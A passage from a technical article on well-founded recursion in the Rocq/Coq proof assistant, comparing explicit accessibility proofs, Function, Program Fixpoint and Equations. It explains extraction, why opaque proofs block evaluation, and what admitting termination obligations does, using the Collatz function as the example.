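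Program's low rating for ease of proof has a related cause. Program makes a function hard to unfold later, which encourages users to prove every property they need while defining it, and Leroy does not want to work that way.

### The extracted code

Extraction shows the difference between the methods most clearly. Pennings prints this OCaml for the `Function` version of gcd (with names shortened here):

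```
let rec gcd a = function
| O -> a
| S n -> gcd (S n) (Nat.modulo a (S n))
```

For Equations he gets this, with the variables renamed:

```
let gcd a b =
  let rec loop p =
    match (let _, second = p in second) with
    | O -> (let first, _ = p in first)
    | S n ->
      let next = (S n, Nat.modulo (let first, _ = p in first) (S n)) in
      loop next
  in loop (a, b)
```

And for the version with an explicit ACC, where he matches on b directly instead of using `Nat.eq_dec` (`gcd` here is short for `gcd_rec`):

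```
let rec gcd a b =
  match b with
  | O -> a
  | S _ -> gcd b (Nat.modulo a b)
```

All three programs compute the same function, but the Equations version packs a and b into a pair before every recursive call and unpacks it afterwards. Pennings attributes this to the way Equations combines the arguments internally. Extraction keeps the pair because it is data, even though its only purpose was to give the recursion a single argument.

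Although `Function` defines its version indirectly, through `gcd_terminate`, the extracted program is clean because extraction keeps only the computation of the number. The construction still leaves a small difference, in that the program passes `S n` where the explicit version passes `b`.

Pennings omits the code for Program Fixpoint because he finds it too cluttered. He says it contains obligations and dependent wrappers, and Leroy complains of unnecessary `let` bindings. Some of the clutter comes from the dependent pair that holds a and b, much as in the Equations version. Neither Leroy nor Pennings timed the programs, so their ratings cover only how the code reads.

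Extraction to OCaml removes the explicit ACC argument. It also removes `PRE` from `iterate`, which becomes a two-line loop that compares x with F x. This is the strongest reason to use Leroy's method if a programmer has to review the OCaml or maintain it next to hand-written code.

### Which method to choose

Coq's tutorial on Equations argues against writing accessibility into programs, but its objections are to `Fix`, not Leroy's method. It says that proofs appear in the middle of the definition, that the user has to reorder the arguments, and that reasoning about the function requires recursion on the accessibility proof, which does not match how people think about the program. Only part of this applies to Leroy's method. The arguments of `gcd_rec` keep their order, and Program can move the decrease proofs out of the definition, though `Acc_inv ACC _` remains. Proofs about `gcd_rec` use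 well-founded induction on `b`, so the user never recurses on `ACC`, but still has to set up the induction by hand and destruct `ACC` each time.

With Equations the user does neither. The tutorial's `nubBy` removes duplicates from a list by filtering the tail, and its definition adds only the annotation `by wf (length l) lt` to the ordinary program. The decrease obligation is the same fact about `filter` as in quicksort. The tutorial then uses `funelim` to prove in about a dozen lines that the result contains no duplicates, without referring to accessibility or list lengths.

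Pennings recommends explicit accessibility when the user wants to extract code and Equations otherwise, which is a sensible default. Equations is also the better choice for programs on types such as `vector`, where most of the work is ruling out impossible cases. The explicit method has a teaching advantage not listed in the table, since students can see every part of it, whereas both plugins work as black boxes. Leroy also recommends the explicit method for the classroom.

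Some programs fit the explicit method better than `Function` regardless of extraction. Leroy's depth-first search of an acyclic graph visits a node x and then runs a local recursive function over the list of its successors, which `Function` does not allow for well-founded recursion. The local function takes a proof that its list is included in `successors x`. This gives each call on a node y a proof that y is a successor of x, which `Acc_inv` turns into an accessibility proof for y. The inclusion proof plays the same role as the membership proofs that Equations users pass to `mapIn`.

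A relation defined directly on the data can also help when a numeric measure is hard to define. *Verified Purely Functional Catenable Real-Time Deques* (2025) describes a Rocq development of double-ended queues with nested types, where a type occurs inside another type constructor in its own definition. Rocq rejects the natural function from such a structure to the sequence of its elements. A measure would have to recurse over the same structure, so Rocq would probably reject it too. The paper mentions recursion on an accessibility proof, in Leroy's style, as a possible solution, but also gives a definition that Rocq accepts as structurally recursive.

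`Function` is still reasonable in files that already use it, since its lemmas need no axioms and its extracted code is clean. `Program Fixpoint` with `wf` or `measure` suits a narrower set of functions, those like `div2` that later proofs rarely need to unfold. For a function with a plain result type, `Program` with an explicit accessibility proof `ACC` gives a definition that unfolds after `destruct ACC` and extracts cleanly.

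## Why an accepted definition may fail to compute

Rocq can accept a function and still be unable to evaluate it. With some definitions of gcd, `Compute (gcd 48 18)` prints 6, but with others it prints a long term that contains the function's code and the arguments 48 and 18. The kernel has checked the termination proofs for both kinds of definition, but evaluation of the second kind stops early because it cannot unfold one particular proof.

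### One constructor per call

According to the Rocq Prover manual, a recursive function unfolds only when its structural argument starts with a constructor. For a well-founded function, this argument is an accessibility proof, so the proof must reduce to a term that starts with `Acc_intro` before the function can unfold.

The version of gcd with an explicit accessibility proof shows this without any generated code. There `gcd a b` is `gcd_rec a b (lt_wf b)`. If `lt_wf` is transparent, gcd 48 18 evaluates like this:

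```
gcd 48 18
--> gcd_rec 48 18 (lt_wf 18)
--> gcd_rec 48 18 (Acc_intro 18 g1)
--> gcd_rec 18 12 (g1 12 d1)
--> gcd_rec 18 12 (Acc_intro 12 g2)
--> gcd_rec 12 6  (g2 6 d2)
--> gcd_rec 12 6  (Acc_intro 6 g3)
--> gcd_rec 6 0   (g3 0 d3)
--> gcd_rec 6 0   (Acc_intro 0 g4)
--> 6
```

Here g1 is the function inside the accessibility proof for 18, and d1 is the proof from `gcd_oblig` that 48 mod 18 is less than 18. The other names follow the same pattern. For each call, Rocq evaluates the accessibility proof until `Acc_intro` appears, then unfolds `gcd_rec` and tests whether the second number is 0. In the first call that number is 18, so `Acc_inv (Acc_intro 18 g1) d1` reduces to `g1 12 d1`, the accessibility proof for the next call. The proof for the last call must also reduce to `Acc_intro`, even though that call makes no recursive call.

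Now let `lt_wf_q` be a copy of `lt_wf` whose proof ends with `Qed`, and use it in the wrapper instead. Evaluation stops after one step:

```
gcd 48 18
--> gcd_rec 48 18 (lt_wf_q 18)
```

The term `lt_wf_q 18` has type `Acc lt 18`, and every closed proof of that type could only have been built with `Acc_intro`. Evaluation makes no use of this fact. It needs the constructor itself, which is inside the opaque proof. Rocq therefore doesn't compute a single remainder, and `Compute` prints the function's code in place of its name:

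```
(fix gcd_rec (a b : nat) (ACC : Acc lt b) {struct ACC} : nat :=
   match ... end) 48 18 (lt_wf_q 18)
```

Even `gcd 6 0` gets stuck, because `gcd_rec` cannot unfold far enough to test whether `b` is 0. The most useful part of such long output is the end, where the last argument contains the name of the proof that did not reduce.

The decrease proofs d1, d2 and d3 come from `gcd_oblig`, which also ends with `Qed`, yet they cause no problem in the first trace because of how g1 uses d1.

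### The step counter inside lt_wf

Coq's library proves `lt_wf` as a special case of `well_founded_ltof`, the general lemma about measures. Both proofs end with `Defined`. For a measure f on a type A, the relation `ltof` makes b smaller than a if f b < f a. Written as a program instead of a tactic script, the proof is in essence this function:

```
Fixpoint build (n : nat) (a : A) : f a < n -> Acc ltof a :=
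  match n with
  | O   => fun H => (* impossible, since H : f a < 0 *)
  | S m => fun H =>
      Acc_intro a (fun b Hb => build m b (* proof of f b < m *))
  end.
```

The lemma itself calls `build (S (f a)) a`. The number n is a counter that starts one above the measure and falls by one for each layer of the accessibility proof. For `lt_wf` the measure is the number itself, so the trace for gcd 48 18 uses these proofs:

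| Call (a, b) | Accessibility proof | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| (48, 18) | `build 19 18 _` | 19 |
| (18, 12) | `build 18 12 _` | 18 |
| (12, 6) | `build 17 6 _` | 17 |
| (6, 0) | `build 16 0 _` | 16 |

The second argument falls by 6 at every call, while the counter falls by 1. The counter cannot run out early because it stays above b.

`build` matches only on n before it returns `Acc_intro`. The decrease proof `Hb` only helps prove f b < m, which the library derives from f b < f a and f a ≤ m with the lemma `Nat.lt_le_trans`. `build` passes this inequality to its next call, which again only passes it on. So `Hb`, `Nat.lt_le_trans` and all the other arithmetic can be opaque. Only the case for counter 0 would use the inequality, to derive a contradiction, and evaluation never reaches that case.

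This explains Leroy's rule that the accessibility argument must be transparent, while the proof of `a mod b < b` can be opaque. In an Inria blog post about running the CompCert compiler inside Coq, he shows the same effect with subset types. His function `succ` adds 1 to an integer greater than 1 and returns the result with a proof that it is greater than 1. `Compute (succ two)` prints a pair of the value 3 and an unevaluated proof. Taking the first component gives just 3, because the number doesn't depend on the opaque proof.

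Leroy points out that transparent proofs in such positions only create bigger terms that evaluation later discards. `Qed` is therefore often the better choice for a decrease proof, even when the user wants the function to compute.

Some well-foundedness proofs inspect the decrease proof. Under the lexicographic order, a pair can be smaller than (x, y) because of its first component or because of its second. The usual proof that (x, y) is accessible matches on the decrease proof to determine which case applies, then recurses on the accessibility of x in the first case and of y in the second. If the decrease proof is an opaque lemma, the first call unfolds, but the second gets stuck on the match. The user can avoid this with a transparent proof that exposes which case applies. The proof of the inequality inside each case can still be opaque.

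### Where each tool keeps the two proofs

The tools differ in which proof the user closes by hand, and this decides what `Qed` does:

| Method | Must reduce | Can be opaque |
|---|---|---|
| `Fix` or explicit `ACC` | the well-foundedness proof | the decrease proofs |
| Program Fixpoint with `wf` or `measure` | the well-foundedness obligation | the decrease obligations |
| `Function` | the combined proof of all obligations | lemmas that this proof uses for the decrease |
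| Equations | the registered `WellFounded` instance | the decrease obligations |

The table assumes a relation like `ltof`, whose well-foundedness proof does not inspect decrease proofs.

Pennings found that his `Function` version of gcd evaluates to 6 if the obligation proof ends with `Defined`, but not if it ends with `Qed`. Opaque accessibility is only part of the reason. `Qed` also makes `gcd_terminate` opaque, the lemma from which `Function` takes the result, and evaluation stops at

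```
match gcd_terminate 48 18 with exist _ v _ => v end
```

Here the number that `gcd` returns is inside the opaque proof, so `Qed` prevents `gcd` from evaluating even when the user has only a decrease to prove. With `{measure id b}`, for example, the only obligation is `a mod S n < S n`. A script that ends with `Defined` can still prove this inequality from an opaque library lemma, because evaluation doesn't inspect it.

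Pennings's Equations version still evaluates to 6 with an opaque obligation, because the obligation only proves the decrease and the term containing it is transparent. The registered proof that `lt` is well-founded is also transparent. If a user registers an opaque proof as the `WellFounded` instance for another relation, the function will probably get stuck, as `gcd_rec` does with `lt_wf_q`.

An Equations function can also appear stuck because of the `Opaque` command, which tells Rocq not to unfold a definition but, unlike `Qed`, can be undone. Leroy's post shows that `Compute`, which compiles terms for a virtual machine, ignores this command, whereas the slower interpreter behind `Eval cbv` obeys it. When he defines x as 2 and makes it opaque, `Compute (x + x)` prints 4, while `Eval cbv` prints a huge term. Equations by default keeps tactics from unfolding its functions, so `Compute` is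 the safer test of whether one of them evaluates.

Program Fixpoint behaves like `Fix`. In Rocq Prover's *Library Corelib.Program.Wf*, `Fix_sub` starts the recursion from the well-foundedness proof. For gcd, Program proves the well-foundedness obligation automatically and makes the proof transparent by default, so gcd should evaluate to 6 even if the user ends the decrease obligation with `Qed`.

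The risk is greater for `div2`, where the manual's session leaves the well-foundedness obligation to the user. Someone who ends every `Next Obligation` with `Qed` gets a complete definition that does not evaluate. The proof of well-foundedness must end with `Defined`, and the lemmas that produce its `Acc_intro` constructors must also be transparent. Then `Compute (div2 7)` should print a pair of 3 and a leftover proof, like Leroy's `succ two`. `proj1_sig (div2 7)` gives the number alone.

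### An opaque lemma in the integer library

A function may fail to compute even if its proof ends with `Defined`. *Coq can't compute a well-founded function on Z, but it works on nat*, an online question with an answer, gives an example. The function sums the numbers from n down to 0. On `nat`, with `lt_wf`, it evaluates to 1275 for the input 50, and `eq_refl` proves that equation. The questioner then wrote the same function on `Z`, Rocq's type of integers.

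The order `<` is not well-founded on integers, because they continue downwards forever. The library's relation `Zwf c` fixes this with a lower bound c. As Rocq Prover's *Library Stdlib.ZArith.Zwf* defines it, x is smaller than y if x < y and c ≤ y. Numbers below c then have nothing smaller than themselves. With `Zwf 0`, the questioner's function on the input 1 printed a term of several pages that ends in

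```
1 (Zwf_well_founded 0 1)
```

In Debian's copy of the Coq 8.16 library file *Zwf.v*, the proof of `Zwf_well_founded` ends with `Qed`. The questioner had already copied the proof and ended the copy with `Defined`, but the function still did not evaluate.

The other cause is inside the proof. Like `build`, it runs on a counter n, with the distance between a and c as the measure. The statement it proves by induction is

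```
forall (n : nat) (a : Z), f a < n \/ a < c -> Acc (Zwf c) a
```

The "or" is needed because a number below c can be accessible even when it is far from c. In the induction step, the proof must show one side of the "or" for a smaller number y. It uses the lemma `Z.le_gt_cases`, which states that c ≤ y or c > y, to choose the side. The next round of the induction matches on this "or" before it produces `Acc_intro`.

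In the transparent copy, the accessibility proof for 10 reduces to `Acc_intro`, so the first call unfolds. The proof for 9 then gets stuck on `Z.le_gt_cases 0 9`. Although 0 ≤ 9 is easy to check, evaluation must unfold the lemma to determine which side of the disjunction it proves, and it can't because the lemma is opaque.

The answer recommends replacing the lemma with `Z_le_gt_dec`, which makes the same comparison but is transparent and returns the result as data. With this change and `Defined`, the function should evaluate. In the Coq 8.16 version, one more line may need changing, because the tactic `lia` proves the "or" when y is below c, and its proofs also rely on opaque lemmas. The questioner's function makes its last call on −1, which is below the bound 0, so evaluation would probably get stuck there until the user chose that side of the "or" explicitly with the tactic `right`.

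The answer also shows how to define the function without changing the library proof, using `Zlt_0_rec`, a recursion principle for nonnegative integers. With this definition, `eq_refl` proves that the sum for 100 is 5050, but the program has to treat negative inputs separately. For functions that stop at or above 0, another option is to use `Z.to_nat` as a measure with `well_founded_ltof`, which is transparent and needs no comparison of integers inside the accessibility proof.

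### Opaque tests in the program

Besides the accessibility proof, `gcd_rec` matches on the result of `Nat.eq_dec b 0`, so this test also has to reduce to `left` or `right`. Leroy's post defines an equality test for natural numbers, `nat_eq`, with the tactic `decide equality` and ends the definition with `Qed`. `Compute (nat_eq 2 2)` then returns `nat_eq 2 2` unchanged. If the definition ends with `Defined` instead, the command returns `left` applied to a proof.

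His harder case was a test for equality of lists whose elements carry proofs. Although it ended with `Defined`, evaluating it produced 40 lines of output instead of an answer. When he made the next opaque proof transparent, evaluation went a little further but returned 200 lines, blocked on a lemma from the standard library. He spent hours copying parts of the library before he found the cause. The code that `decide equality` generates matches on the proof that the first elements are equal before it decides between `left` and `right`. Without that unnecessary match, the same test computes well even with opaque proofs.

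When a well-founded function gets stuck even though its accessibility proof reduces, the next thing to check is whether one of its tests matches on a proof too early.

### What Qed leaves unchanged

Systems and Formalisms Lab's *Computing with opaque proofs* compares opaque constants with axioms, but only with regard to computation. A lemma whose proof ends with `Qed` is opaque but still has a complete proof that Rocq has checked, whereas an axiom needs no proof.

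The function's mathematical properties do not change either. The theorem `gcd_rec_correct` holds for every accessibility proof, so gcd still provably returns the greatest common divisor with `lt_wf_q`. The statement gcd 48 18 = 6 is still a theorem, but its shortest proof, `reflexivity`, fails because that tactic evaluates both sides and compares the results. The same failure affects larger proofs by reflection, in which a verified program decides a question and the proof consists of running it.

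Extraction erases accessibility and decrease proofs whether they are opaque or not, so the OCaml code for gcd is the same either way. With `Function`, erasure alone is not enough because the computation is inside `gcd_terminate`, but extraction can still produce the program because it uses the bodies of opaque definitions by default.

A stuck evaluation is therefore weak evidence about whether a function terminates. An admitted proof can also block evaluation, which is more serious because the admitted statement has not been proved. Someone who only wants to prove theorems about a function or extract it may never need to evaluate it inside Rocq.

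### Making the function compute

The direct remedy is to make transparent every lemma that evaluation has to unfold. A measure into the natural numbers needs no changes, because `well_founded_ltof` is already transparent. Other relations can take more work. The Systems and Formalisms Lab warns that the user has to replace `Qed` with `Defined` in all the lemmas that the proof depends on, and Leroy's search through the library shows how long that can take. In well-founded recursion, the user can reduce this work by separating the arithmetic from the parts that produce `Acc_intro` and changing only the latter.

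A second remedy puts enough constructors in front of the opaque proof that evaluation never reaches it. The Rocq Prover library contains a function for this, `Acc_intro_generator`. With its name shortened to `gen`, it is equivalent to:

```
Fixpoint gen (n : nat) (w : well_founded R) : well_founded R :=
  match n with
  | O   => w
  | S m => fun x => Acc_intro x (fun y _ => gen m (gen m w) y)
  end.
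```

For n = 0 it returns the original proof. For S m it adds one constructor and calls itself twice with m, so each increment of n doubles the number of constructors and adds one, giving 0, 1, 3, 7, and in general 2^n − 1. The underscore in `fun y _` stands for the decrease proof, which these layers don't need because `w` proves every element accessible, including y.

The call gcd 48 18 needs four constructors. With n = 2 there are three, and evaluation would stop at `gcd_rec 6 0 (lt_wf_q 0)`, one step before the answer. With n = 3 there are seven, and it returns 6. stdpp, a widely used extension of the standard library, wraps the generator under the name `wf_guard` and suggests n = 32:

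```
Definition gcd (a b : nat) : nat :=
  gcd_rec a b (wf_guard 32 lt_wf_q b).
```

This gives 4,294,967,295 constructors. According to stdpp, a computation reaches other limits of the implementation before it uses them all up. Rocq builds each one only when a call takes apart the one before. Debian's copy of the same file, *well_founded.v*, credits the trick to Georges Gonthier, who described it on the Coq mailing list in 2007. The Coq library file for `Function` defines a version with n = 100, presumably so that functions with an opaque well-foundedness lemma can compute if the user ends the obligation proof with `Defined`.

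The guard weakens the protection that the constructor rule gives. Suppose b is a variable. With the ordinary `lt_wf`, the counter starts at S b, so `gcd a b` can unfold once, but the next layer needs to match on b and stops. With the guard, the accessibility proof starts with a constructor even when b is a variable. A tactic that evaluates inside the branches of the program could then unfold the recursive call in the second branch, then the one inside that, for four billion levels. For this reason stdpp adds a `Strategy` command that makes Rocq delay expanding `wf_guard`. If a result carries a proof, that proof may also contain the guard, so it is safer to take the data out with `proj1_sig` before printing.

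The Systems and Formalisms Lab uses a similar idea for equality proofs. Its example appends an element to a vector of length n. The result has length n + 1, but the desired type has length S n, so the program converts between the two types with the library's proof that n + 1 = S n. That proof is opaque, and the conversion matches on it, so evaluation gets stuck. A small function fixes this by taking the opaque proof, comparing the two numbers with `Nat.eq_dec`, and returning the transparent proof from the comparison. The comparison cannot fail, because the opaque proof guarantees that the numbers are equal. This works for any type with decidable equality and leaves the library unchanged, but it adds a comparison every time the program runs inside Rocq.

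The last remedy is to rewrite with the unfolding equation instead of evaluating the function. The equation is a theorem, so this works even if the termination proof ended with `Qed`. Reducing `gcd 48 18` to 6 takes four rewrites with `gcd_equation`, each followed by simplification of the remainder and the `match`. In Equations, the single tactic `simp gcd` does the rewriting. Under Program Fixpoint, the user first has to prove the equation.

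Rewriting works well for a handful of calls and where evaluation cannot help, as with `gcd a 0` for an unknown `a`. But every call adds a step to the proof, so a computation with thousands of calls produces a very large proof term, while `reflexivity` on a transparent function would produce a constant-size one. Rewriting also doesn't help `Compute` evaluate the function. It is the easiest choice for occasional examples in a file that is mostly about theorems. If proofs depend on running the function, it is better to start with a measure that has a transparent well-foundedness proof and keep `wf_guard` for relations whose proofs come from someone else's library.

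## What happens when termination is admitted or left as a premise

Rocq accepts recursive functions without a termination proof if the user admits an obligation or makes termination a premise of the function. The value of such a function depends on whether the assumed statement is true, which Rocq does not check.

The Collatz sequence is a good test case because nobody knows whether it always ends. Starting from a number n, halve n if it is even and replace it by 3n + 1 if it is odd. From 3 this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is seven steps. The Collatz conjecture, open since the 1930s, states that every positive number reaches 1. This function counts the steps and stops when n is at most 1:

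```
Program Fixpoint steps (n : nat) {measure n} : nat :=
  if le_lt_dec n 1 then 0
  else if sumbool_of_bool (Nat.even n)
       then S (steps (n / 2))
       else S (steps (3 * n + 1)).
```

The test `le_lt_dec n 1` returns a proof of n ≤ 1 or of 1 < n, so the obligations for both recursive calls have 1 < n as a hypothesis. Program creates three obligations:

1. n / 2 < n, if n is even and greater than 1;
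2. 3n + 1 < n, if n is odd and greater than 1;
3. the relation given by the measure is well-founded.

A library lemma about division proves obligation 1, and obligation 3 follows from `lt_wf`. Obligation 2 is false, so completing this definition requires admitting that obligation without proof.

### admit, Admitted and Admit Obligations

The tactic `admit` gives up the current goal in a proof and lets the user continue with the others, but it does not declare anything. `Qed` and `Defined` reject a proof that contains an admitted goal, because they pass only complete proof terms to the kernel. The user has to fill the gap or end the proof with `Admitted`.

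According to Coq's manual chapter on proof mode, `Admitted` declares the initial goal as an axiom, regardless of how much of the proof the user has finished. Suppose a lemma covers both even and odd n, and the user proves the even case and applies `admit` to the odd one. `Admitted` then makes the whole lemma an axiom and discards the proof of the even case.

`Admit Obligations` applies `Admitted` to every open obligation. In the Coq 8.16 source on OCaml's package site, the command finds an open obligation that does not depend on another open one, starts its proof, admits it and repeats. *Source file g_obligations.ml* from Rocq 9.2 shows that the command can take the name of a function. Without a name, it admits the obligations of all unfinished definitions, so a user who wants to skip one proof about `steps` may also admit obligations of an unrelated function. It also admits holes that stand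 for data, which adds an axiom that some number or list exists without providing one.

A library can change what `admit` does. Debian's *admit.v*, a file in its package of the Rocq standard library, consists of two lines:

```
Axiom proof_admitted : False.
Ltac admit := case proof_admitted.
```

With this definition, `admit` closes any goal by case analysis on a proof of `False`. The resulting term is complete, so `Qed` and `Defined` accept it. Every skipped proof in the file then depends on the same axiom, `proof_admitted`, which is contradictory even if each skipped statement is true. A script that ends in `Qed` may therefore still use `admit`, unless the tactic has its ordinary meaning.

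According to the Rocq Prover manual, `Admit Obligations` does not work with structurally recursive programs. The likely reason is that some of their obligations must be transparent, and an axiom has no proof for the guard condition to check. For some of these obligations, Coq 8.16 reports "Obligation should be transparent but was declared opaque" and suggests `Defined`, which doesn't help a user who has no proof. Obligations that do not involve the function, such as the decrease obligations of `qs_rec`, can be opaque, so admitting them should work, although the manual makes no exception for them.

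### What each tool defines after an admission

The same unproved claim leaves different objects behind in each tool:

| Method | Axiom | Function and generated lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Program Fixpoint | one for each admitted obligation, here `steps_obligation_2` | `steps` exists; Program generates no lemmas |
| `Function`, closed with `Admitted` | `steps_tcc`, the conjunction of all obligations | `steps`, `steps_equation` and the induction principles should exist |
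| Equations with `Next Obligation` | one for each admitted obligation, with a numbered name | `steps`, its equations and `steps_elim` should exist |
| `Equations?`, closed with `Admitted` | none | nothing exists |
| Explicit `ACC` | the admitted lemma, under the user's own name | the function exists; there are no generated lemmas |

The Coq source shows how Program Fixpoint handles an admitted obligation. Rocq declares the obligation as an axiom and enters it in Program's table as if it were the missing proof. After the last obligation, Rocq completes `steps` as it does after real proofs, so `steps` is an ordinary definition with the axiom as a constant in its body. The axiom's statement is the original obligation, not the simplified goal on the user's screen.

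`Function` keeps its obligations in one interactive proof, outside Program's table, so `Admit Obligations` does not affect them. Closing the proof with `Admitted` turns their whole conjunction into an axiom. For `steps` with `{wf lt n}`, the axiom would include the false claim about odd n, the true claim about even n, and the well-foundedness of `lt`. According to *Module Funind_plugin.Gen_principle*, the plugin opens the same kind of proof object as an ordinary lemma. In Coq 8.16, closing such a proof with `Admitted` also runs any follow-up code attached to it, so the plugin should go on to build `steps_terminate`, `steps` and the lemmas from the axiom. This is an inference from the source. Running `Check steps_equation` after an `Admitted` would show whether the lemma exists.

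The two modes of Equations handle admitted obligations differently. The plain command stores its obligations in Program's table. After the last admission, Rocq declares the definition and then runs the code that Equations attached to it, which derives the equations and the induction principle. `Equations?` opens a special kind of proof, for which Coq 8.16 has follow-up code after `Qed` or `Defined` but none after `Admitted`. If one goal was open at the start, the source indicates that `Admitted` ends the proof without declaring an axiom or a function. If there were several goals, it fails with an internal error. The first later use of `steps` would then produce an error. The plain command is therefore the better choice for admitting an obligation in Equations.

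When a function recurses on an explicit accessibility proof, the user states the decrease as a separate lemma and closes it with `Admitted`. Rocq still accepts the function, because the guard condition does not unfold decrease proofs. However, Rocq would reject Leroy's `iterate` if the user admitted `iterate_acc`, which the guard condition has to unfold.

Separate lemmas are useful with the other tools too. If the user states only the odd case as a lemma, admits it and uses it in the proof of `steps_tcc`, that proof can end with `Defined`. The only axiom is then the claim about odd numbers, which the user can give a descriptive name.

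### A measure that makes every theorem provable

With the measure version of `steps`, the admitted obligation 2 is this axiom, in simplified form:

```
steps_obligation_2 :
  forall n : nat, (forall m : nat, m < n -> nat) ->
    1 < n -> Nat.even n = false -> 3 * n + 1 < n
```

The argument of type `forall m : nat, m < n -> nat` is the recursive function, which Program puts in the context of the obligation. Any function of that type will do, including one that always returns 0. The smallest odd number greater than 1 is 3, and for 3 the axiom claims that 10 is less than 3:

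```
Lemma absurd : False.
Proof.
  assert (H : 3 * 3 + 1 < 3).
  { apply (steps_obligation_2 3 (fun _ _ => 0)); [lia | reflexivity]. }
  lia.
Qed.
```

Every proposition follows from `absurd`, so `steps 3 = 7`, `steps 3 = 8` and `0 = 1` can all be proved in this file and in any file that imports it. The kernel correctly accepts these proofs, since each one follows from the axioms.

`steps` may still terminate on every input, and it has on every input anyone has tried. But n is the wrong measure, because its value can rise on the way to 1, so admitting the obligation adds a false axiom. A false termination claim is therefore a much more serious problem for the theorems in a file than for the program, which may be correct.

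Theorems that don't use the axiom are unaffected. But the definition of `steps` contains the axiom, so every theorem about `steps` depends on it, including true ones. For example, `steps (2 * n) = S (steps n)` holds for every positive n and can be proved by unfolding one call, but the proof still depends on an axiom that also implies the theorem's negation. To remove that dependency, the user has to redefine `steps` without the false obligation and run the proof again.

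### How far evaluation gets

The admitted decrease does not stop evaluation immediately, because `build`, the function inside `well_founded_ltof`, matches on its counter and not on the decrease proof. For `lt_wf` the counter starts at n + 1. Program's proof of obligation 3 takes apart one layer of `lt_wf` per call, so the same counts apply:

| Call | Accessibility proof | Claim that it carries | Result |
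|---|---|---|---|
| `steps 3` | `build 4 3 _` | 3 < 4 | unfolds |
| `steps 10` | `build 3 10 _` | 10 < 3 | unfolds |
| `steps 5` | `build 2 5 _` | 5 < 2 | unfolds |
| `steps 16` | `build 1 16 _` | 16 < 1 | unfolds |
| `steps 8` | `build 0 8 _` | 8 < 0 | stuck |

From the second call on, the claims are false and depend on the axiom, but `build` only passes them along. At counter 0 there is no constructor to return, so the proof derives a contradiction from 8 < 0. Evaluation cannot complete this derivation because the derivation relies on an axiom. `Compute (steps 3)` therefore prints four successors around a long unevaluated term.

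For other inputs, evaluation finishes. The accessibility proof for n provides n + 1 constructors, and evaluation uses one more than the number of steps in the sequence, so `steps n` evaluates fully if the sequence takes at most n steps. `Compute (steps 5)` correctly prints 5 and `Compute (steps 10)` correctly prints 6, although both computations pass through an odd number and use the false axiom. From 27 the sequence takes 111 steps, and evaluation stops after 28 calls. Someone who tests only a few convenient inputs could easily miss the problem.

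### A relation whose well-foundedness is an open problem

A relation that follows the sequence itself avoids the false obligation:

```
Definition next (n : nat) : nat :=
  if Nat.even n then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1.

Definition R (y x : nat) : Prop := 1 < x /\ y = next x.

Lemma collatz : well_founded R.
Admitted.
```

Under `R`, y is smaller than x if y is the next Collatz value after x and x is greater than 1. Replacing `{measure n}` with `{wf R n}` makes both decrease obligations trivial, because each recursive call passes the next value. The only difficult obligation is now well-foundedness, which `collatz` proves.

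This axiom is the Collatz conjecture. Under R, nothing is smaller than 0 or 1, so both are accessible. A number x above 1 has exactly one smaller element, `next x`, so x is accessible if and only if `next x` is. By induction, the accessible numbers are those whose sequence reaches 0 or 1, and `well_founded R` means that every number is accessible.

If the conjecture is true, the axiom cannot lead to a contradiction, and theorems about `steps` are true as well. If it is false because some other cycle exists, a finite computation in Rocq could refute the axiom, and `False` would be provable as before. A sequence that grows forever would also make the axiom false, but a contradiction would follow only if it were provable in Rocq that the sequence never comes down. Nobody knows which case is true, so a theorem about this `steps` is best described as holding if the Collatz conjecture does.

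The condition `1 < x` in R is easy to forget, but without it the admitted lemma `well_founded R` would be provably false. 4 would be smaller than 1, 2 smaller than 4, and 1 smaller than 2, which gives an infinite descending chain. The decrease obligations would still be trivial, and the statement of the lemma would look the same.

Evaluation works less well here than with the false measure. The accessibility proof for 3 is `collatz 3`, an axiom applied to a number, so `steps 3` doesn't unfold even once. Neither does `steps 1`, although its answer needs no recursion. With `wf_guard 32 collatz`, which puts constructors in front of the axiom, `Compute (steps 3)` returns 7. Evaluation can therefore fail with a true assumption and succeed with a false one, so its result doesn't show whether the assumption holds.

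### Termination as a premise

A user can avoid the axiom by passing the assumption to the function as an argument, as in Leroy's method:

```
Fixpoint steps_rec (n : nat) (ACC : Acc R n) : nat :=
  match le_lt_dec n 1 with
  | left _   => 0
  | right GT =>
      S (steps_rec (next n) (Acc_inv ACC (conj GT eq_refl)))
  end.
```

Here `conj GT eq_refl` proves that `next n` is smaller than n under R. The kernel accepts the definition without any axiom. A wrapper like the one for Leroy's gcd would require proving the Collatz conjecture, so `ACC` stays in the type.

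The function is still useful. A proof of `Acc R 3` takes eight applications of `Acc_intro`, one for each number in the sequence from 3 to 1. If the proof is transparent, `steps_rec 3` applied to it evaluates to 7. A theorem of the form `forall n (ACC : Acc R n), ...` is a complete result about all numbers whose sequence ends, but it doesn't cover any whose sequence doesn't.

The premise can also be one that no caller can satisfy. Let `R'` be the relation without the condition `1 < x`. Every number then has a smaller element, namely the next Collatz value, so no number is accessible:

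```
Definition R' (y x : nat) : Prop := y = next x.

Lemma none (x : nat) : Acc R' x -> False.
Proof.
  induction 1 as [z _ IH]. exact (IH (next z) eq_refl).
Qed.
```

The kernel also accepts a version of `steps_rec` that takes `Acc R' n`. But for every `n` and every proof of `Acc R' n`, one can show that this version returns 7, or any other number, because the premise implies `False`. Such theorems are correct and use no axiom, but they are vacuous because no input satisfies the premise. The quickest safeguard is to prove the premise for at least one interesting argument. This works for `R` with 3, but for `R'` the attempt never ends.

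Sections make premises less visible. A section is a part of a file in which several definitions share assumptions:

```
Section Collatz.
  Hypothesis collatz : well_founded R.
  Definition steps (n : nat) : nat := steps_rec n (collatz n).
  Lemma steps_3 : steps 3 = 7.
  ...
End Collatz.
```

Inside the section, `steps` has type `nat -> nat`, and the lemma reads as an unconditional fact. When the section closes, Rocq adds the hypothesis to everything that uses it. The type of `steps` becomes `well_founded R -> nat -> nat`, and the lemma becomes

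```
steps_3 : forall collatz : well_founded R, steps collatz 3 = 7
```

The examples in Coq's manual show this effect with `Check` and `Print` after the section ends. They also show that a `Proof using` annotation can attach a hypothesis the proof doesn't need, which would make a theorem look more conditional than it is. A reader who sees only the section's text has to look back to its opening lines to find the premise. Outside any section, the same `Hypothesis` line declares an axiom.

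The false claim about odd numbers could also be a section hypothesis. The theorems that depend on it would then have it as a premise. They would be vacuous, but nobody could use them to prove 0 = 1 elsewhere without first proving that 3n + 1 < n. A premise is therefore safer than an axiom when the author is unsure of the assumption. It also appears in the theorem's statement, whereas an admitted obligation does not.

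### Switching off the guard condition

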